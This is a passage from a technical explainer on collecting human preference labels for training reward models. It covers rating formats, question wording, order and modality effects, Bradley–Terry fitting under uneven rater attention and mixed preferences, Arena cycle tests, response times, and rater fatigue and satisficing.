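Wider gaps are easier to learn from a small number of labels, but larger sets leave out comparisons in the middle of the range. A median answer has a one in 16 chance of being the best of five and the same chance of being the worst, so if the developer keeps only the best and the worst, it enters the data one time in eight, whereas with pairs it always does. Pukdee and colleagues recommend larger sets when labels are scarce and smaller ones when producing answers is the main constraint. Their analysis assumes that the rater always finds the best answer, which is difficult with five long answers to read.

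### What "better" means

Asking for one overall judgment is fast but doesn't record the rater's reasons. Asking for a separate judgment on each criterion reveals some of those reasons but requires more questions per item. Dsouza and Kovatchev report that Ouyang and colleagues used both, collecting an overall score from 1 to 7 and eleven binary judgments on matters such as toxicity for each answer.

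The same choice arises with long conversations. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where the public compares two models. The site had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Users can vote on a whole conversation or react to single messages. Voting once is quicker than reacting to each message, but it doesn't show which message decided the vote.

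The wording of the question can change the label even when the rater and the answers stay the same. For example, two replies to the savings question might both correct the user's mistake. The short reply gives only a figure, 11.9 years with annual compounding. The long reply gives "about 12 years", explains that interest earns interest, and suggests dividing 72 by the interest rate next time.

A rater who is asked which reply is more accurate should pick the short one, since 11.9 is closer to the exact figure. If she is asked which is more helpful, she will probably pick the long one, because it clears up the user's misunderstanding. If she is asked which she would rather receive, she may go back to the short one, because she already understands compounding. None of these labels is a mistake, but a developer who asks only which reply is "better" will get a mixture of answers to all three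 questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A developer can address these differences in interpretation by writing a clearer question, but might train different assistants for raters who want different things. Asking raters how they understood the word might expose the problem, but repeating items won't, because a rater can apply her own reading consistently.

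The phrasing of the material also matters. Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings of how harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests that the team considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The analysis covered only three such pairs, and some raters may have seen real differences between the requests.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed only the question in one experiment. Raters compared clips of a vehicle in a simple driving game, where each move loses a point, a coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. One clip could collect more points while the other showed better decisions. Rewording the question moved raters towards the standard the team wanted, but the effect was statistically significant only in some settings.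 Training the raters made them conform more closely, although in a follow-up they failed to apply one of the standards to a new task. The results suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on a line of instructions alone, though judging a driving game is quite different from judging chatbot answers.

### Order, and reading versus listening

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested whether people judge the same words differently when they hear them instead of reading them. They took 100 prompts, each with two answers, from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with 21 language models, and turned the answers into speech. They recruited 106 people through Prolific and kept the 94 who passed an attention check. One group read the answers and the other listened to them. Spoken answers have to come one after the other, so the readers also received theirs in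 sequence to keep the conditions comparable. Participants scored each answer on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number, then chose a winner or a tie. Each answer received about nine scores from each group.

The average scores of readers and listeners favoured the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, where chance would give 50. Averages of nine scores are still noisy when two answers are close, and agreement rose when the team counted only pairs with a clearer gap. But noise is unlikely to explain all the disagreement, because a statistical test showed that the effect of listening varied from prompt to prompt. The winner changed for 68% of prompts that made sense only with the previous turn, compared with 35% of self-contained prompts.

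Listeners also chose a winner on smaller differences, typically scoring the two answers 20 points apart, compared with 34 for readers. If a developer counted every gap below 30 points as a tie, more than half of the listeners' choices would become ties, but fewer than half of the readers'. Text labels are therefore a doubtful guide for training a voice assistant, though speech labels take longer to collect, at 136 seconds per pair compared with 79 for text.

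In both groups, the second answer scored about 2.6 points higher than it would have in first place. Shuffling the order deals with most of this and takes no extra time. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A on its merits, and coming second adds ten percentage points to an answer's share of the vote. A then wins 50% of votes when it comes first and 70% when it comes second, which averages 60%. The position effect becomes noise, though raters who saw opposite orders will disagree more often. If one model's answers always came second, the same effect would bias the results in that model's favour.

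Showing every pair in both orders directly checks for order bias but doubles the work. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order. Broukhim and colleagues recommend slider scores for speech because a developer can estimate the advantage of being presented second and subtract it, which is impossible with a single choice.

An uneven split between first and second answers does not by itself prove a position effect. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, raters preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%. But the first answers also received more top marks when raters scored each answer alone, so they were probably just better.

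### Matching the format to the purpose

The best format depends on what the developer plans to do with the labels.

| Purpose | Suitable format | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separating answers of similar quality | Two answers side by side, with a tie button | Doesn't show whether either answer is good |
| Checking answers against a fixed standard | Separate scores | Many equal scores, and raters use the scale differently |
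| Learning from few labels when answers are cheap to produce | Best of several | More reading, and few comparisons between middling answers |
| Finding out why an answer wins | One judgment per criterion | More questions, and the developer must decide how to weigh them |
| Training a voice assistant | Spoken answers with slider scores | Much slower than text |

A developer can also combine formats. For *Command A*, raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, could mark common failures, and then chose between the two answers on the five-point preference scale. This takes longer than a single click, but it shows whether the preferred answer was good and where a rater's scores contradict her choice, though not which of the two to believe. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled the scores and choices for every pair, overall agreement rose only from 0.44 to 0.45.

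## What pairwise choices can and cannot reveal

When raters split almost evenly between two answers, a reward model learns to give both nearly the same score. But one answer may be much better, and most raters may have missed the difference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the answers are close in value from those where the difference is hard to notice.

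### Close and hidden differences

Suppose the user whose savings grow at 6% adds that the fund charges 2% a year. Growth after the fee is about 4%, so the money doubles in about 18 years. If two answers both give 18 years and one is slightly clearer, they are close in quality. If one answer gives 18 years and the other leaves out the fee and gets 12 after a page of tidy arithmetic, the difference is large. Raters can see that the figures disagree, but they have to work through the calculation to know which is right.

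Xing's model of a single choice is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = d + a\,\delta$$

where P is the chance that the rater picks the better answer. The true difference δ is the gap in quality she would find if she took everything relevant into account. The attention multiplier a is how strongly that gap affects her choice on this pair. The default tendency d is a pull towards one answer for some other reason, such as its position or format.

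If the close pair has a true difference of 0.15 and an attention multiplier of 1, the log-odds are 0.15 and 54% of raters pick the better answer. The pair with the forgotten fee produces the same log-odds and the same vote if its true difference is 3 but its attention multiplier is only 0.05. If the wrong answer in that pair also has a friendlier opening, with a pull of 0.5 in its favour, the log-odds fall to −0.35 and only 41% of raters pick the better answer.

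The attention multiplier differs from the effort share e, which is how often a rater takes care. A rater who always takes care may still have a multiplier near zero on a pair she lacks the knowledge to judge.

Xing takes the idea from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. In that theory, *a* equals one divided by the cost of information, so a difference that is hard to check has little effect on the choice. Xing assumes the formula for preference labels rather than deriving it from the theory.

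There is some direct evidence that the multiplier varies between people. Xing reanalysed a 2017 experiment in which 25 participants judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, over 31,854 trials. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. The same difference moved some participants' log-odds six times as much as others'. Eyesight may account for part of that range, and judging angles is much simpler than judging chatbot answers.

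### The cycle test

One set of scores can reproduce the votes only if the log-odds add up. If A scores 0.4 above B and B scores 2.0 above C, then A has to score 2.4 above C. Put another way, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A must cancel:

$$\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA}=0$$

where ℓ_AB is the log-odds that raters choose A over B. Xing proves that scores fitting every vote share exactly exist if, and only if, this sum is zero around every loop of compared answers. If there are no default tendencies and attention is the same on every pair, the votes pass, since every true difference is multiplied by the same number. When attention varies from pair to pair, they generally fail.

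Single scores for each answer can fail to fit the votes even when the preferences aren't circular. Suppose A beats B with 60% of the vote, A beats C with 60%, and B beats C with 88%. The majorities rank the answers consistently as A, B, C. But the log-odds are about 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, so the loop from A to B to C and back to A adds up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, and single scores fit only if that sum is zero. With the other two results unchanged, A would have to beat C with 92% of the vote.

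Votes can also pass the test and still be badly biased. If raters give every answer with a friendly opening the same bonus of 0.5, the log-odds still cancel, and the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of each friendly answer.

A developer can build preference data so that a single score always fits. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that this happens if, for each prompt, the winning answers come from one source and the losing answers come independently from another, such as a strong model and a weak one. The score then measures how much more likely the strong model is to write an answer than the weak one is, which may not be what users want.

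Few preference datasets can be used to test for loops, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The test needs many votes on each of these pairs, but most pairs get one label. Pairs taken from one rater's ranking can't be used either, because a ranking can't contain a loop.

### How the second-best answer can score highest

Developers fit Bradley–Terry scores whether or not the votes pass. Xing gives an example, using the vote shares above, in which answers A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, but the fit ranks B above A. B and C might work through the problem in the same steps, so that C's mistake stands out when they are side by side, while A takes a different route and is hard to compare with either. The attention multiplier is 2 for B against C, 0.4 for A against B, and 0.2 for A against C. Multiplying by the true differences of 1, 1 and 2 gives log-odds of 2.0, 0.4 and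 0.4. The example has no default tendencies, and every majority favours the better answer.

When votes are not too lopsided, the Bradley–Terry fit is close to least squares: it picks the scores whose gaps come nearest to the observed log-odds. With C's score set to zero and equal numbers of votes on each pair, the scores minimise

$$(r_A-r_B-0.4)^2+(r_A-0.4)^2+(r_B-2.0)^2$$

At the minimum, a small change in either score makes no difference, which gives two equations:

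$$2r_A-r_B=0.8,\qquad 2r_B-r_A=1.6$$

The solution is r_A = 1.07 and r_B = 1.33, so B ranks above A. The target gaps around the loop fail to cancel by 2.0, and each fitted gap misses its target by a third of that, 0.67. Solving the logistic version exactly also ranks B above A, with 1.11 for B and 0.98 for A, so the approximation did not cause the reversal.

When every pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by average win rate. A wins 60% of its votes against each rival, so its average is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%. B therefore ranks above A, even though it loses to A in direct comparisons, because its large margin over C raises its average.

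The order also depends on how often the developer compares each pair. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit matches the vote shares as closely as possible, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If raters compared A and B three times as often as the other pairs, the least-squares scores would be 1.26 for A and 1.14 for B, so A would rank first again even though no rater's preferences had changed.

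### Rival explanations of the same votes

Xing shows that votes alone can't separate quality, attention and default tendencies, so even a better formula couldn't recover the true order from them. For any set of quality scores and any attention multipliers, some set of default tendencies will make them fit the votes perfectly. The table gives three explanations of the same three votes, each of which predicts 60%, 60% and 88%.

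| Explanation | Quality of A, B, C | Attention (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Default tendency (A–B, A–C, B–C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven attention | 2, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A is far better, but raters barely notice | 10, 1, 0 | 0.044, 0.04, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C is best, but raters lean towards the others | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.4, 2.4, 3.0 |

A larger reward model or a million more labels won't help a developer choose between these rows, because each label depends only on the total, d + aδ. If the developer assumes there are no default tendencies, the majorities give the right order for each pair, but the sizes of the differences remain unknown.

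To learn whether a near-even vote means that the answers were close or that raters couldn't see the difference, developers can change what raters see or measure something besides their choices. On the savings pair, for example, they could show some raters the fee calculation. If the vote moved from 54% to 90%, the difference had been hidden, but if it stayed at 54%, the answers were probably close. Xing recommends testing how extra time, better access to information and help from AI change what labels reveal.

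### How many labels a faint difference needs

Even when the only question is which of two answers is better, low attention is expensive. Suppose there is no default tendency and the developer knows both a and the size of the true difference δ, but not which answer it favours. Xing proves that, to keep the chance of a wrong verdict at or below α, the number of labels n must be at least

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{a^2\delta^2}$$

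At an error rate of 5%, the numerator is 4 × 0.9² = 3.24. If aδ is 0.1, so that 52.5% of raters pick the better answer, the developer needs at least 3.24/0.01 = 324 labels. If aδ is 0.02, so that 50.5% pick it, the minimum is 3.24/0.0004 = 8,100. The best method available here, taking the majority vote, needs about 1,080 labels in the first case and 27,000 in the second. If a is zero, no number of labels is enough.

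A pair with a true difference of 0.1 and full attention needs as many labels to settle as a pair with a true difference of 5 and an attention multiplier of 0.02. A developer who never settles the first pair loses almost nothing, but one who never settles the second may train the assistant to give bad answers.

Because a is squared, closer attention can help far more than extra labels. Suppose raters who get five times as long per pair attend five times as closely, which raises aδ from 0.02 to 0.1. The minimum falls from 8,100 labels to 324, and total rater time falls by four-fifths. Whether extra time increases attention that much is an open question. Many vendors set tight time allowances, which discourage close attention.

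Low attention also weakens the common rule of labeling the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain. In the standard model, a label reveals most about the score gap when the vote is near 50–50. But if the vote is even because a is close to zero, each label is almost random, and a developer who follows the rule will keep paying for such labels.

### Raters who want different things

The votes in the reversal example could also come from raters who all pay full attention. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, 28% rank them B, C, A, and 12% rank them C, B, A. Then A beats B with 60%, A beats C with 60%, and B beats C with 88%, as before.

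Ranking B first is less clearly a mistake in this version. A is the favourite of 60% of raters but the last choice of the other 40%, while nobody ranks B last. Whether the fit is wrong depends on why raters voted as they did, which the votes don't show.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what she was told to look for or how tired she was. The paper proves that, when all pairs are equally likely to appear, a Bradley–Terry fit combines these influences by average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to direct preference optimisation.

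The Borda count ignores how much each choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and asks them whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the students are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each, while it is worth +20 to each of the others. On average, mentioning the grants is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = +3.2 per student. But the students vote 80–20 against it, so the reward model scores the answer that leaves out the grants 1.39 higher.

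Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably correct this from comparisons alone, because even unlimited comparisons don't contain enough information to rank answers by their average value to people. A fitted model does give the right order if raters' individual departures from the average are equally large and equally random for every answer, as might be true of minor differences in taste. It is least reliable when an answer matters a lot to a minority. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving weight to strong feelings can let the people with the most extreme ones control the result.

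Pooling also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If one in six of A's supporters in the example falsely placed C above B, B's average win rate would drop from 64% to 59%, and A would take the lead. Hired raters have little to gain from this, but organised users of a public voting site might benefit.

Sometimes pooling produces a circle even though every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the vote. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers have long disputed whether individuals have circular preferences, but that groups can have them either way. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if there are no exact ties and no such circle, some set of scores agrees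 with every majority. In the reversal example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would do so, but the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't find scores that do.

Richer labels can reveal groups of raters with different preferences. If each rater ranked all three answers, the developer would see the groups directly. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this requires rankings of at least three answers, because pairs alone can't identify the types of rater behind them. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) suggest asking some raters the same question twice and letting some abstain. When a vote splits 50–50 because raters hold firm but opposite views, two different raters disagree half the time, but a rater asked twice always gives the same answer. If everyone is guessing, both kinds of disagreement occur half the time. If most raters see no difference between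 the answers, they will abstain when they can.

In the simulations, forced choices alone identified the right case about as often as chance, while repeats and abstentions together did so reliably. The method assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, so a rater who remembers her earlier guess and repeats it will appear to have a firm preference. The method also can't detect differences that raters miss. Raters who don't check the fund's fee may abstain or guess, just as they would if the answers were equally good.

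### The evidence from Arena

Xing ran the cycle test on 57,477 votes from Arena, treating each language model as a single item and pooling its answers to all prompts, which gave enough votes on each pair. Dropping ties (31% of all votes) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

The cyclic share, the part of the variation in log-odds that no set of scores can account for, was 4.2%. Some cyclic variation would appear by chance even if one set of scores described the preferences perfectly, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them (p = 0.008).

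The misfit is small. After allowing for sampling error, a single score loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit carried by a fair coin flip. A leaderboard based on these votes would probably look much the same with a more flexible model. The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 or 200, but counting each tie as half a win for each side weakened it to p = 0.06.

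The test is even weaker as evidence for limited attention, because pooling votes from many visitors and many kinds of prompt could produce the same pattern even if every visitor paid full attention. Xing acknowledges this, and also that the site chose which models to compare. When the votes were split by subject, coding had the highest cyclic share, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, but with so few votes this could be chance (p = 0.088). Mathematics showed no excess, which is some evidence against the attention explanation, since a wrong step in a proof is at least as easy to miss as a bug.

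### Models that allow cycles

One response is to give up the single score. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, each answer gets a list of numbers, and a formula combines two lists to predict the vote. With two numbers per answer, (x, y), the log-odds that A beats B are

$$x_A\,y_B - y_A\,x_B$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign. If every answer has the same y, the formula reduces to an ordinary difference between scores. But if three answers are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with 70% of the vote (log-odds of 0.87). Zhang and colleagues' model predicted circular preferences almost perfectly on data built to contain them, while a Bradley–Terry model did about as well as guessing.

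Modelling cycles helps much less on ordinary data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can pick a correct or preferred answer from several. With Llama-3.1-8B, the Bradley–Terry model scored 70.10% and the best version of the circular model 70.08%. A hybrid that adds a circular part to an ordinary score reached 70.95%. With the smaller Gemma-2B, the hybrid scored 57.63% against 55.93% for Bradley–Terry. The hybrid's gains of one or two points fit the small cyclic share in the Arena votes.

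Training an assistant on such a model takes a different method, because there is no single score to maximise. The usual aim is a mix of answers that no rival can beat more than half the time. With Gemma-2B as the preference model, an assistant trained using Huang and colleagues' hybrid and a method designed for it won 46.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 40.9% for one trained using Bradley–Terry. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers. The training method differed as well as the preference model, so the gain can't all be attributed to the circular part.

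A model of this kind could fix the error in the reversal example, because it can reproduce all three vote shares and so predict that A beats B. But it can't recover a difference that raters missed. If a friendly opening leads 59% of raters to choose the answer that left out the fee, a more flexible model will only predict that 59% more accurately.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to give each answer a range of possible scores. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance that A beats B is

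$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the result to a probability. A wide spread marks an answer on which hidden context matters.

They tested this on an early Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't show which criterion applied to each pair. When they trained on the helpfulness labels alone, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness labels alone and fell to 53% for the combined data, so the method had detected the mixture.

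The spread of scores can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers and checked how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. A version that learns a full range of scores for each answer did so 32.1% of the time when they used the average, but only 13.4% when they used the bottom 1% of the range. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The models date from 2023, but the logic still applies, because using the bottom of the range gives a low score to an answer that some raters would strongly reject, even if most like it.

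A developer can't tell from the spread whether raters disagreed or failed to notice a difference. The formula divides the difference between the means by the spread, so doubling both spreads has the same effect on the vote as halving the attention multiplier. A wide spread is a reason to look more closely at the pair, but the developer has to read the answers to find the cause.

### Response times

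People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and it gets there sooner when the difference between the options is large. In the task with tilted bars, participants took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing calculated that a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits, which is still very little but adds up over many labels.

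Response times could be most useful when nearly everyone picks the same option, because it then takes a great many labels to tell a large difference from a very large one. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) shows that, with a simple kind of reward model, the error of ordinary preference learning can grow exponentially with the size of the reward scores. It also shows that using response times reduces this error if the drift-diffusion account is right. The supporting experiments used preferences between images.

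For text, the evidence so far on using response times to measure preference strength is discouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorted each rater's comparisons by speed and trained a reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. Sorting within each rater keeps naturally quick raters from looking more certain than slow ones. With simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. It performed poorly on MultiPref, a dataset of real labels from 227 crowdworkers. Those raters also had to state how strong their preference was, judge several criteria and justify their choice, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work obscured the link between response time and preference strength. Even without it, long answers would be a problem because raters would spend most of their time reading.

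MultiPref has four labels per pair. When Kaufmann and colleagues set a larger gap between the two responses in pairs on which the raters agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 3.0 percentage points. Using raters' own statements of how strongly they felt raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

Raters' speed and agreement are unlikely to reveal a difference that the raters don't notice. The participants who judged the bars could always see both bars, but a rater may not notice that an answer left out the fund's fee. Raters who miss the omission have no reason to decide faster than they would between two equally good answers, and they will split as evenly as they would on a close pair. Kaufmann and colleagues' method would then treat the pair as a weak preference, and the reward model would learn a small difference in quality when the true difference is large.

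## Scheduling the work: fatigue, shortcuts and drift

A rater who has been working for a long time may be less likely to notice that an answer left out the fund's fee. She might do the sum on the fifth pair of the day and skip it on the fiftieth. Labels can also get worse for reasons other than fatigue, and a break that helps a tired rater won't help one who has been guessing since her first item.

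### Four patterns in a work log

Tiredness builds up within a session and eases with rest. Long-term decline is a loss of quality over weeks or months of the same work. Satisficing means giving an answer good enough to finish the task instead of working out the best one, and it can begin with the first item. A rater's standards can also shift even if her effort doesn't drop, for example if a stock phrase she once accepted starts to annoy her.

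A developer can look for these patterns if the log records the time of each label, the side of the screen each answer appeared on, and the rater's choices on repeated items.

| Pattern | Speed | Runs of identical labels | Position preference | Changed answers to repeated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Faster or erratic late in a session, normal after a break | Longer late in a session | Stronger late in a session | More changes late in a session |
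| Long-term decline | Changes over weeks, with no recovery after rest | Longer from week to week | Stronger from week to week | More changes in later weeks |
| Satisficing from the start | Fast from the first items | Long from the first items | Strong from the first items | Many changes, unless the rater follows a fixed rule |
| Shifting standards | Little change | Little change | None | Changes mostly in one direction |

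Each sign has innocent explanations. People get faster with practice, and they may get better too. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites three earlier studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. Long runs of picks on the same side also occur by chance. When software shuffles the two answers, a careful rater should pick the left one about half the time. Over 200 pairs, she has about an even chance of picking the same side eight or more times in a row. A run of 15 or more would occur in only about one in 175 sets of 200 pairs.

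### Within a session

The largest measurement of tiredness in paid labelling comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analysed several hundred thousand scores that people gave to web pages. The judges chose one of five grades, from "bad" to "perfect", which were set 25 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores rose by 1.09 points for each hour of a session, equivalent to one page in 23 moving up a grade every hour. Consecutive scores also grew more alike, and each label took about 0.16 seconds less than the one before.

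Thomas and colleagues think tired judges find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it, although the interface may also have made the favourable buttons easier to click. The effect is small, but Bing trained and tested these judges, audited their work and paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to hurry. The team expects larger effects among people with less training and more to gain from working quickly.

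The rise in scores was steepest at either end of the working day, but at night scores fell the longer a judge worked, so a developer can't correct for tiredness by subtracting a fixed amount per hour. In a comparison, a general rise in generosity would mostly cancel out because both answers would benefit. The shorter times and more uniform scores matter more for preference labels, since a rater who checks less may miss a large difference between two answers.

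Across more than 300 million small tasks on Microsoft's platform, accuracy on known-answer questions was about 0.3% lower for each extra kind of task a person did that day, so changing tasks to relieve boredom may not improve accuracy. Switching may not be the cause of the lower accuracy, though, since people doing badly at one task may look for another.

### Over weeks and months

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) tested whether crowdworkers get worse over long periods. It examined three jobs on MTurk, one lasting nine months and two lasting three. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked questions and answers written by others. The analysis covered workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, roughly five to seven hours of work.

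Hata and colleagues report an average fall in accuracy of about 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. The averages for the separate jobs changed less, falling from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions, and rising from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. Checking also became about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds an item to under 3.4, and since accuracy rose too, the speed in this case was a sign of practice.

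Hata and colleagues classed about 7% of the workers writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions as satisficing, or taking shortcuts, because these workers reused the same generic sentences for almost any image. The sentences were true, so an accuracy check alone would not have caught the problem. A rater who always picks the longer answer could be just as hard to catch, because each choice might be defensible.

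The team also ran an experiment in which some workers had to score 96% on known-answer questions and others only 70%. Half of each group could see their score and the threshold. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four conditions. Liu and colleagues' model of pay suggests that workers who could see the 70% threshold would let their accuracy fall towards it, and they didn't. But skipping a four-second question saves little effort, so the result is weaker evidence about long comparisons. The strict threshold mainly made people leave. Of the 267 workers who could see it, 200 stopped once their score fell below it.

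The long-term result is also limited because crowdworkers who grew tired of the job could stop, and those who stopped early never reached 100 tasks. A contractor with a fixed shift is less free to stop. Hata and colleagues also measured time as a share of each worker's whole stay on the job, so the average would not show an hour of poor work at the end of every afternoon.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students with a fixed amount of work to finish labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, by the feeling they expressed. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 labels during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, with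 a clear rise for two of the three students. The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were working on autopilot.

The runs are weaker evidence than they look. In the finished dataset, 15% of the labels are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. A careful rater who used labels in those proportions on shuffled tweets would average

$$\frac{1}{1-(0.15^2+0.42^2+0.43^2)}\approx 1.6$$

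labels per run. An average of 1.9 is therefore only a modest excess, and a batch with more negative tweets could raise the figure by itself.

The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the three labels for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three came within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy and apply similar standards. Speed did not explain the fall in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, while agreement held steady, and they had spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed on than on the others.

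But the students also spread the later batches over the most days, and those batches coincided with tests and the end of the semester. The students couldn't see one another's labels, though near-perfect agreement within the same minute would also be expected if they were talking. With only three raters, we can't separate the effects of tiredness, exams and diverging standards. Together with Hata and colleagues' much larger sample, the study suggests that long projects don't necessarily reduce quality, but may do so when a few busy people have to finish the work.

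### Shifting standards

The first label a Bing judge gave in a session also influenced the labels that followed. A judge whose first label was "bad" was 9% more likely than usual to use "bad" later in the session and 14% less likely to use "perfect". When the first label was "perfect", later "perfect" labels were 47% more common. The queries and pages came in random order, so the quality of the first page should not have predicted the quality of the rest. The second label was the most likely to match the first, and the influence faded after about ten labels.

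The hour mattered more, with average scores ranging from 3.8 points below the overall mean in the small hours to 2.7 points above it earlier in the day. The pattern remained after Thomas and colleagues accounted for which judges were working. Versions of the search engine typically differ by a few points at most, so a new version could appear to win because people judged it at lunchtime and the old one at 4 a.m. A side-by-side comparison avoids this error because the rater judges both answers at the same time, but the error can return when a developer compares win rates from separate batches.

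### The gap in the evidence on assistant answers

No public study appears to have used a clear measure of accuracy to track how well raters compare assistant answers over a working day. The only figures come from *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025), which split 15 professional raters into three groups of five. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour for raters who made a simple choice between two answers, by 0.06 for those who used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 for those who used sliders that allowed for hesitation. These figures are too unclear to use because Du doesn't define quality or give session lengths or margins of error. If quality meant the share of correct labels, a rater making simple choices who began with a perfect score would be at 36% after eight hours, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

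Other studies of preferences used sessions too short to show what happens over a working day. Text sessions in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment averaged 27 minutes, and those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* took about 30. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that most large public datasets lack the repeated items and timing data needed to measure how stable a rater's choices are. They did find some repeats in PRISM, where one rater scored a reply that merely echoed the prompt at 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.

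The rating task in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) was closer to a day's work. Seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six criteria, with a median time of 5.2 minutes per pair, or about five hours each. The researchers plotted each person's pace to watch for fatigue. They kept the labels of one very fast rater, a professional reader, partly because the pace stayed steady and partly because the labels did not skew the results. A steady pace is some evidence against growing fatigue, but it can't rule out satisficing, because someone who skims every pair also keeps a steady pace.

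In studies of simpler tasks, people speed up, repeat labels and change their standards, but these studies are a poor guide to how much accuracy falls in long comparisons. Hata and colleagues' workers checked an item in three to five seconds, while raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. At that pace, a rater would make fewer than 70 choices in an eight-hour day. The sustained reading may be more tiring than quick checks, though the slower pace may also make the work less monotonous. Studies of single tweets or web pages also can't show which of two answers a tired rater would favour.

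### When tiredness becomes bias

The harm depends on what a rater does when she stops reading carefully. Liu and colleagues' effort formula assumes that she flips a coin, but she may take a shortcut instead:

$$P(A)=e\,p+(1-e)\,q$$

As before, e is the share of pairs she judges with care. p is the chance that she picks A after careful reading, and q is the chance that she picks A without careful reading. Quick cues, such as length, tidy formatting or a friendly opening, can push q well above or below the 0.5 expected from random choice.

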